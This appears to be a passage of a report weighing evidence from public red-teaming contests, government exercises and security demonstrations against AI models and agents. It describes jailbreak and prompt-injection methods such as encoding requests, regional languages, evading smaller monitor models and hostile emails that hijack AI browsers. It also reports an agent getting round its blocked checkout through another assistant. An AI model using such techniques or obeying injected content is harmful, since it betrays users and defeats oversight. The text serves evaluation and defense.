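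AISI attributes most of the differences in safeguards to how much effort companies put into building and testing them. It also describes how greater capability can weaken safeguards. Companies often use a smaller model to monitor a larger one. If the larger model understands a language or code that the monitor does not, an attacker can use that language or code to communicate with the larger model undetected.

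Longer reasoning had mixed effects on resistance to attacks. In the 2026 reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off. In 2025, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. A shop that pays for a smarter model or a longer reasoning mode can't assume that either will stop prompt injections.

### Why real attacks should succeed less often

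Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to redirect an agent. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, including details such as the ID of the email to mark as read. A fraudster attacking the shop would have to find out the refund function's name and what information it needs.

The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around their models, so the results reflect the models' own resistance. A company that uses good filters should do better. Ten of the 13 models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may or may not have affected the results.

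These rates are not a strict upper bound, because the average includes beginners and a specialist might succeed far more often. The contest also did not cover attacks that unfold over several exchanges. The rates are best read as a generous estimate of how often an ordinary attempt succeeds when it has to stay hidden. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low rate is a real risk for agents that read thousands of outside messages a day, though the number of successful attacks depends on how many of those messages are hostile.

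### How far ordinary attackers get

A ten-day capture-the-flag contest in September 2025 was more informative about attackers than the Gray Swan contests, which mainly provide information about models. HackerOne and the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box ran the contest, in which players proved success by extracting a hidden string or reaching a set goal. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks.

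Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98% of the 217 people they count as active players solved the first task and about 34% solved the last. The first figure is high partly because anyone who tried the first task, failed and left does not count as active. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last. Of the 170 active players who opened the last task, 44% solved it.

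The easier tasks took little time, and half of the active players solved their first task within about 20 minutes of opening one. Encoding a request or putting it in an unusual format reliably got past filters that looked for particular patterns. The last task was to obtain private performance reviews from an assistant that gave different people different access rights. It usually took several steps, and some teams found a route that the designers had not intended.

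Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that simple safeguards are trivial to bypass but layered ones frustrate even skilled players. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but the organisers did not test the same task with and without each layer, so the results can't show which layer stopped people. Also, 47 of the 217 players never opened the last task, so some may have run out of time or interest.

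They also report, on weaker evidence, that players did better at manipulating an AI's output (82.5%) than at extracting data from it (74.6%). But the second figure appears to be the average for all 11 tasks. Based on the number of players who solved each task, the average for the nine data tasks is about 72%, or about 77% without the difficult last task. Because there were only two output tasks, the difference could easily come from how hard the designers made each task.

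### How long experts need

AISI's experts try to find universal jailbreaks and record how long it takes. They count a jailbreak as successful only if it reliably gets answers that break the company's policy and are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI's best-known comparison involves two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The published times for these and for two later OpenAI models are:

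| System | Type of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack |
| System released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours is about 40-fold, and AISI thinks a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The two times are not fully comparable, because the experts already knew of an attack that worked on the first system. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had needed to invent that attack. If someone published the attack on the second system, the next person might need only minutes, until the company blocked it.

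In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) calls time a "pretty rough metric". AISI's testers also learn from each model they attack. If their skills improve, a model that takes them as many hours to break as one did a year earlier has a stronger defense.

The improvement was uneven, too. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some systems.

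Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. People who have the weights need few resources to remove the training that makes a model refuse, and they can switch off any separate monitor. The developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

Companies often build a separate monitor for biological misuse, which does nothing to stop a customer who wants a refund that a shop doesn't allow. Strong protection against biological misuse is therefore poor evidence that a model will protect a shop that uses it.

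### Tests of newer models

In the spring of 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks that an agent carries out in several steps, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

AISI and OpenAI put GPT-5.6, which came out in July, through several rounds of testing and repair. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round reported in OpenAI's system card. Many took only hours to develop, and they did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each message.

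These times don't show whether the trend that AISI found for biological misuse has continued, because the subject and the testers' access were different. But they suggest that several hours of expert work could still be enough in an area where OpenAI had invested heavily.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 AI chip. At first, the best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running, but it succeeded on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The drop to zero shows that OpenAI stopped one attack, but AISI's repeated successes are better evidence of what a determined expert could do next.

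The same contrast appears in tests of prompt injection. On OpenAI's set of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That perfect score mostly shows that the older test had become too easy. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that when Gray Swan tried attacks from its Arena on Sol, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27%.

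GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. That leaves about one request in 12 for the other safeguards to catch. These failures could also be more serious, because Astra is more capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

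Indirect Prompt Injection Black, the Gray Swan contest that opened in October 2026, should provide a broader comparison of recent models, but Gray Swan does not appear to have published results by early December. The results will be hard to compare with those of March 2026. The prize fund was more than seven times as large, which may have attracted better attackers, and the public Arena now uses models with their guardrails on. Attackers could therefore succeed less often because of better filters, even if the models themselves had not improved.

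## What public exercises run with governments have found

Since 2023, the US and Singaporean governments have helped run exercises that recruited far beyond the usual hackers and AI specialists. Participants looked more for false answers, stereotypes and leaked secrets than for ways to hijack agents. Companies have since replaced most of the models, so the success rates are out of date, but the exercises are still the best evidence on whether the general public finds faults that companies' own teams miss.

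### DEF CON, August 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge was the first public event of this kind. AI Village, SeedAI and the AI evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence organised it. Alan Mislove, then an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the office helped design the tasks around risks the administration had already listed, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Participants included hackers and people from community organisations and 16 community colleges.

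Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models for the Defcon contest, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with them. Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, an average of less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all.

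Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) gives these results:

| What participants tried to get | Submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or administrator rights on an invented firm's network | More than half |
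| False legal information | 45% |
| "Overcorrection", such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
| A statement that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for a human rights violation, such as forced child labour | 20% |

Participants made only about one submission for every six conversations, so these percentages probably overstate how often an attempt worked. A wrong sum is also easier to recognise than an excuse for child labour, which may explain part of the gap between the top and bottom rows.

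The Washington Post concluded that chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into making inaccurate statements. The table only partly supports this. The models mostly refused to excuse abuses, but they revealed secrets in more than half of the submissions on tasks that tested for this.

Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Similarly, a customer who misremembers a shop's 30-day return limit as 60 days might, without intending any harm, get its AI support agent to confirm the mistake.

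The organisers thought this could happen often. In the summary of their report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they point out that people tell chatbots about their preferences and circumstances as they would another person. Hackers who manipulate people do much the same, so an innocent user can push a model towards the answer they hope to hear.

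Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report and headed Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. The results are a good reason to test for this, but they can't show which problem is bigger, because the contest measured how often submitted attempts succeeded and not how often ordinary users start from a false premise or how much it harms them.

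The two accounts differ on role-play. The organisers list it among the successful strategies, along with asking for a story, but the newspaper reports that the models largely resisted requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. Perhaps companies had trained their models to refuse these well-known characters but not new ones.

Reassuringly, the models did not push users towards more extreme views when those users wrote aggressively. They usually matched the user's tone, which can still reinforce a harmful opinion. In a few cases they calmed the conversation down.

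The event's results could not be used to rank the companies, because the organisers analysed the replies without vendors' names attached. The targets were also not equivalent, since some vendors supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied whole systems with extra filters. Staff from two of the companies, Google and Cohere, helped write the report. At the following year's event, participants were asked for systematic evidence about a single model. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described that event as "less flashy and more procedural".

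### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST wanted to know how AI applications behave in use as well as under attack. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) began with an online red-teaming exercise that Humane Intelligence ran in September and October 2024. Any US resident over 18 could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

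Participants attacked three models in three scenarios. These sound trivial, but NIST (2025) meant each to stand in for something more serious:

- A television guide must not reveal plot twists. Spoilers represent private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- A meal planner must respect allergies and other preferences. It represents the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- A travel adviser must not invent places or routes. It represents AI that states falsehoods with confidence.

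If testers try to extract harmless secrets, such as the ending of a comedy series, the organiser can let anyone take part and discuss the results openly. But companies train their models much harder to withhold weapons instructions than spoilers, so a model's record on spoilers is weak evidence of how well it withholds dangerous information.

Under the rules, an application failed if it gave out prohibited information or withheld information that the user was allowed to have. For example, a television guide would fail if it refused to name an actor's other programmes.

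Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the full pilot. The published measurements seem to come from a smaller group than the 457. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* reports that 51 red-teamers took part between December 2024 and January 2025, after the online exercise ended. Another 19 people used the applications for ordinary purposes as field testers, and a third test used a fixed set of prompts.

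Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the three tests, judging whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and in another 111 cases they could not tell. In a second set of labels, which NIST calls calibrated, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Yes made up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The failure rate seems to depend a good deal on how the judges work, even for something as simple as a spoiler.

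NIST combined the annotators' labels with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the results for three of the applications:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
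| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the worst of the three. Each application used a different model for a different task, and NIST had not yet worked out how uncertain the scores were, so they don't establish that the travel adviser's model is the safest.

The differences within each row are more instructive, although the three tests used partly different questions. Red-teaming produced the worst score only for the travel adviser. The television guide did worst in ordinary use, mainly because testers found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The testers reported no spoilers, but annotators who read the ordinary-use dialogues found broken rules. Either the testers missed some spoilers or the annotators counted information the guide had wrongly withheld.

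The meal planner scored poorly on a small number of scripted prompts, but the people who planned meals with it were fairly content. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have overlooked mistakes, that the model may cope badly with automated single questions, or that the scripted prompts may not resemble what people ask. A company that had run only one of the three tests would have missed this discrepancy.

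NIST concluded only that an evaluator can combine the three kinds of test so that readers can trace a score back to the answers behind it. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for people who want to run similar evaluations. So far, ARIA has contributed more to methods than to knowledge about particular products.

### The CAMLIS exercise and its missing report

The 30 highest scorers from the online exercise were invited to attack commercial products in person. They met in October 2024 at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. One of them, a humanities scholar who describes the event in *Red Teaming 2*, was surprised by how well ordinary language worked against the safeguards, without any technical method.

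According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, four companies supplied targets. Meta provided its Llama model, and Anote a platform for building AI models. Synthesia contributed a tool that makes videos with artificial presenters, and Robust Intelligence, which belongs to Cisco, a security product. All four sent staff to the event.

The participants also tested NIST's own guidance, a profile of generative AI risks and suggested countermeasures known as AI 600-1. Two teams tried to produce failures in six risk categories, then judged how useful the categories had been and found some too vague to use in practice. This may have been the most useful result for NIST, because testers can't report a violation if they can't tell where a category begins.

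The Decoder reports that the teams found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report behind it. It could include many variations on a few methods or mostly concern a single product, and there is no public count of failed attempts. The examples in four languages are more persuasive because they point to a specific gap that other testers can look for.

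The participants wrote a report, but the government never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies was very difficult even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government was not the only obstacle. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction. All these explanations come from unnamed people, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the humanities scholar confirms that the report was not published and points to the date, January 2025.

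It does not seem to have appeared since. Kennedy and colleagues presented a short paper at the same conference a year later. They describe the exercise and call its results scientifically significant, but they don't list the findings and refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST's pilot report of November 2025 covers the tests of the meal, travel and television applications.

The four suppliers probably learned a good deal, since their staff were present. People who build products on Llama and people who rely on NIST's risk categories lost out. A company with customers who write in Gujarati would have had good reason to want the report.

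In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for much the same kind of testing, including AI hackathons. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It is unclear whether the hackathons have taken place, and no results from one seem to be public as of early December 2026. Gray Swan, a company, ran an agent contest that CAISI helped to analyse, and NIST expected the data to improve CAISI's own security tests.

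### Singapore's test of cultural bias, 2024

Most tests of AI bias concentrate on North America and Western Europe. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran an exercise to test models for stereotypes common in Asia. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), which IMDA wrote with Humane Intelligence, describes the exercise.

Before testing began, specialists in each of nine countries chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most. They started from the categories in a common English-language benchmark, but India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance. Each country also helped decide what counted as harmful, so that annotators would not apply one society's standard to another.

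In November 2024, 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore. They tested four code-named models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and AI Singapore. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) told them to write as ordinary users, not as attackers. They flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them (60%).

Questions that framed a stereotype as a compliment worked particularly well. Models named the richest city in China and the province with the prettiest people in South Korea, though they might have refused to name the poorest or the ugliest. A filter for insults would probably miss such answers.

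Participants needed only one message for 86.1% of the accepted cases, which shows that bias was easy to find. However, the percentage is partly a result of the scoring, which the organisers designed to encourage single messages because they are easier to turn into a benchmark.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases and English for 30.6%. These percentages don't measure how often attempts in each language succeeded, and the difference could arise because participants made more or better attempts in their own languages. IMDA acknowledges that language skills influenced the result.

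### Singapore's test of data leaks, 2026

The second Singapore exercise allowed a better comparison. In January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications, each of which was supposed to protect a secret string. They attacked the same seven applications in English and in a regional language, within three hours in total.

Everyone extracted at least one secret in each language, but only six people solved all seven applications in both. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, gives success rates for four types of attack:

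| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent behind wording or nuance that the system does not recognise | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Asking for the secret in an encoded or broken-up form | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The systems were weaker in regional languages than in English against some attacks, but not all. The clearest case was encoded requests, which had a success rate almost two and a half times as high in regional languages. Presenting the request as part of another task worked about equally well in both, and appeals to authority or custom worked better in English.

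The English results were poor as well. IMDA writes that the English applications could effectively identify the intent behind differently worded prompts, but attacks that disguised that intent still succeeded almost half the time. A company that only raised its protection in other languages to the English level would still have a vulnerable application.

IMDA's early account, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), reports that one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get a secret from an application in English, while a single simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, worked immediately.

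The full report has another Khmer example, in which the English and Khmer requests differed in more than language. In English, the tester asked for hints and got only vague ones. In Khmer, the tester posed as a language learner who wanted to be taught a word, and the application revealed the password. IMDA accepts that the second approach may have worked partly because it was cleverer. To isolate the effect of language, someone would have to translate each request exactly and try it many times in both languages.

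The applications sometimes answered the same prompt differently, so some of the instant successes may have been luck. Practice could also have distorted the averages, because anyone who had already solved an application in English would have known what to try in the second language.

Even with these problems, the evidence for a language gap is fairly strong because it comes from several sources. The CAMLIS teams found one in Llama, and Gaikwad's small experiment with translated requests found one in a different version of the same model. The gap also seems to vary by language. Vietnamese participants solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but did much worse when they tried Vietnamese prompts on applications set up for other languages, such as Malay.

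The Singapore results come from two fairly small models with downloadable weights, a version of Google's Gemma and a regional model built on it. Larger commercial models may have smaller gaps between languages, but a shop that serves Cambodian customers should still test its agent in Khmer.

### Does a broad public find what companies miss?

Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too alike and tend to search for harms that the developer has defined, while general lists of risks fit local circumstances badly. They also expect public exercises to help small companies that can't afford their own red team. Several of these authors worked for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, so they are partly assessing their own events.

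The list of harms from Singapore is the best support for their case. A team in California could have tested for caste bias, but it might not have thought to, and it would have needed people who could recognise the bias in Hindi. The CAMLIS findings in Marathi and Telugu also support their case, as does the false-premise problem at DEF CON, where an ordinary way of asking questions worked better than the tricks that security specialists already knew.

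None of the exercises tested the claim directly, though. That would require giving an in-house team and a public group the same system and the same amount of time, then comparing what they found. Companies also keep many internal results private, so a fault new to the participants may be one the developer already knows about and has decided to tolerate.

The results also depend on who took part. The participants at CAMLIS were the top 30 scorers from an exercise with 457 people, and partner institutes chose the experts who went to Singapore. In December 2024, IMDA ran an online version of the bias test, and 308 people produced 1,887 accepted cases, about six each. The 54 experts had produced about 25 each in half a day. Annotators accepted 61% of the online reports, almost the same share as for the experts, so the online participants were no worse at recognising bias. They may have produced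 fewer cases only because they spent less time on the test. An open call followed by invitations to the best performers, as in the American exercises, seems a good way to get both variety and skill.

Such exercises take a lot of labor. The two Singapore bias tests produced 5,313 reports in ten languages, and trained people had to judge them all. IMDA calls this work very resource-intensive and is looking for ways to automate it, starting with benchmarks built from the participants' data.

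Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. Like Majumdar and colleagues, they think the testing comes too late, because the public can judge finished systems but not shape them. Better recruitment can't solve this problem. They also ask whether the public in these events is being protected or used.

They do see a benefit in public education, because participants learn how these systems fail and can then use them more carefully. Such education is probably the most dependable result of a short event such as DEF CON's, where participants had 50 minutes, which was long enough to see a chatbot invent facts but too short to investigate thoroughly.

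The CAMLIS participants had even less power than those Singh and colleagues describe, because they could not get their findings published. Organisers could prevent this by agreeing in writing, before testing starts, on a publication date and on who may remove details for security reasons. Volunteers would then know whether their work would serve the public or only the companies taking part.

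## Demonstrating vulnerabilities to lawmakers, buyers and the public

A showcase can reach lawmakers, buyers and members of the public who would never read a table of attack success rates, but it leaves out most of what such a table contains. Suppose the shop's engineers show their directors how an invented customer forwards a fake courier notice and the support agent sends 40 euros to a stranger's bank account. That one success is enough to show that an attacker can hijack this version of the agent with these settings, and to refute anyone who said it was impossible.

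The directors can't tell from the demonstration how often the attack works. The shop's testers got two misdirected refunds in 200 attempts, the first on attempt 131, but the demonstration would look the same if every email worked. The directors also can't tell how much harm the agent adds. If the staff it replaced used to fall for the same notice, the agent may be no worse than they were.

### The House session of April 2026

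On 22 April 2026, members of the US House questioned AI models that would help plan a terrorist attack. The House Homeland Security Committee held the closed session with NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The researchers Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led the session, according to Battafarano in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*. NCITE students and members of Congress typed requests about attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models answered in detail.

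*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico story reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes a demonstration for House members. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said that models without safeguards also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The models came from the US and abroad, but the presenters concealed the models' names.

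The presenters distinguished "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, from "abliterated" ones. Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse, usually by altering its weights. In NCITE's research, users asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on the Washington celebration of America's 250th anniversary. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

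Lawmakers could learn little from this contrast about a guarded product's safeguards, because nobody had to get past them. Customers reach Claude and ChatGPT through the companies' servers and can't alter the weights. If the shop deleted its 50-euro cap and then showed the agent refunding 5,000 euros, the directors would learn nothing about whether a fraudster could beat the cap. The censored model's refusal is also weak evidence, since the users asked bluntly and apparently didn't try to disguise the request. Lawmakers could have left too worried about guarded products because of the abliterated model's answers, or too reassured by the censored model's refusal.

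The session is much better evidence about models with downloadable weights, because people can share copies with the refusals already removed. Representative Andy Ogles said that most of the tools in the demonstration were easy to get off the shelf. Neither account mentions notifying the models' developers, who could not have repaired the altered copies anyway. The session is therefore more relevant to whether developers should release weights than to what filters a chatbot needs.

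Neither account mentions experts checking the answers or comparing them with search results. An answer about a nuclear bomb could be a workable plan or a summary of an encyclopaedia article. Garbarino got his answer quickly, which shows that the model is convenient, but not that it told him anything a kidnapper couldn't easily look up.

Someone who sees only a headline can mistake such a demonstration for an attack. OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the session as an incident with "realized harm" on the grounds that the models produced harmful text. But they produced it in a briefing, and nobody reported an injury or an attack. The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

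### A guarded chatbot at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI gave a reporter a demonstration that was more informative about safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused several versions of the request. The experts then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe and a list of materials and equipment.

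Here the experts did have to overcome refusals, and readers learn roughly how much work that took. If the first success came after 5,000 prompts, the success rate would be 0.02% per prompt. That low rate would offer little protection if an attacker could let a program run overnight. Closing accounts that sent thousands of requests about anthrax would offer more, but the article does not cover whether the testers faced such a limit.

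The New York Times withheld the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the team shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. The article does not describe what the company changed or report an independent check of the recipe. Outsiders therefore have to trust AISI's judgment that the answer was dangerous, although its staff are better placed to judge that than most people who give such demonstrations.

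### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro, has stricter rules of evidence. Contestants must make each attack work on a fully patched product, in front of the organisers and within a time limit, and submit a paper explaining it. Vendors know in advance which categories of product will be targets but not which flaws the contestants have found. They then have 90 days to issue a fix before the organisers publish the technical details, according to Trend Micro.

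*Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) explains the rules for attacking coding agents, which write and run software for a user. The attack had to start from something the attacker controlled, such as a web page or a collection of code, and exploit the agent during a common task. A jailbreak counted only if it crossed a security boundary, such as the one that stops a web page from running programs on a visitor's computer. Attacks that worked only in an unsafe mode did not count. Neither the House session nor AISI's anthrax demonstration would have qualified under these rules.

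The contest took place from 14 to 16 May 2026. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, lists failures and already-known flaws beside the successes. The results for coding agents over the three days were:

| Target | Entries | Worked with new flaws | Worked, but with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
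| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 entries worked, but this isn't an attack success rate, because contestants develop their attacks beforehand and people who found nothing have no reason to enter. The figures also can't be used to rank the products. The column for known flaws isn't reassuring about Anthropic, because an attack on a fully patched product works only if the flaw is still there, and Anthropic already knew about at least one of the flaws.

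Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the problems in all three companies' agents to similar causes, which lie in the system around the model. The agents rely on older developer tools that can do more than is safe in this setting, and ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge.

OpenAI has fixed at least two of the Codex flaws. One let an attacker run code on the victim's computer through a malicious web page or file because Codex did not properly check its configuration settings, according to *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) from the Zero Day Initiative, the part of Trend Micro that runs the contest. The other required the victim to open a malicious folder, according to a second notice from the same group. Both notices give 2 June as the date the flaw was reported to OpenAI, and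 both were public on 10 September, 100 days later. They describe the type of flaw and what the victim has to do but contain no working attack. The contest results do not show whether Anthropic and Cursor have fixed the flaws in their products.

### AI browsers and coding agents at Black Hat

In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. An AI browser can read pages, fill in forms and click on a user's behalf, and it can access accounts the user is already logged in to. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the targets as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge.

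All the attacks were indirect prompt injections. In one, a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox containing a hostile email, and the agent shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) reports that the attack worked even in a mode that asks the user before acting. In another, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase for the attacker, so Atlas asked Amazon's AI assistant to place the order. A test of Atlas alone could have counted the blocked checkout as a success for its safeguards.

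Zenity told all five vendors about its findings before the talk. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity had informed OpenAI in January and that OpenAI acknowledged the report. Some vendors issued fixes, while others replied that the products were working as intended. Perplexity blocked its browser's access to files on the user's computer, but Zenity got past the fix twice. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August, days after the talk.

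CTech and Notebookcheck do not report how many attempts failed. A buyer can conclude that an agent with access to email and files needs tighter permissions, but cannot tell which of the five browsers is safest.

Another security company, Novee, showed attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the same conference. In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) reports that the researchers attacked the vendors' own code repositories, which used default configurations. The attack could begin with a single post on a project's public issue tracker. The researchers could steal credentials in the attacks on Anthropic and Google.

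All three vendors made changes. Anthropic issued several patches while the researchers were still reporting their findings. Google changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs without a person present. OpenAI separated the stages of its own automated work and warned users not to trust a file of instructions that an attacker could edit. The demonstration is more useful to buyers because it used default settings, so no vendor could blame the result on an unusual setup.

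### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaks, claimed to have broken its restrictions with prompts written by several AI agents. The evidence included screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions.

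SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had bypassed the model's refusals, but Anthropic's main protections against the worst misuse are separate filters. Anthropic said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed these filters to obtain truly dangerous material.

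A screenshot can't establish which model wrote an answer. When Fable 5's filters detect a request in a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A conversation that began with Fable 5 could therefore contain an answer from Opus. This may have happened here, although SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic thought had produced the answers. A complete record with the model's name beside each reply would have helped. Anthropic's evidence was no easier to check, because outsiders can't read its usage records.

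The two sides also used "jailbreak" differently, so much of the public argument could have been about the word. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. Under the broader definition used here, getting a model past a refusal it should have maintained is enough. Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of June, allows for "minor" jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour unlikely to be harmful, and places all those reported for Fable 5 by then in that group.

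A separate claim, with better evidence, came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Their report led to the US government order under which Anthropic temporarily suspended the model. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and found that several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

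This comparison shows that the Amazon examples did not depend on any ability unique to Fable 5. It doesn't rule out that the same method would have drawn more dangerous output from the model on a harder task. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result.

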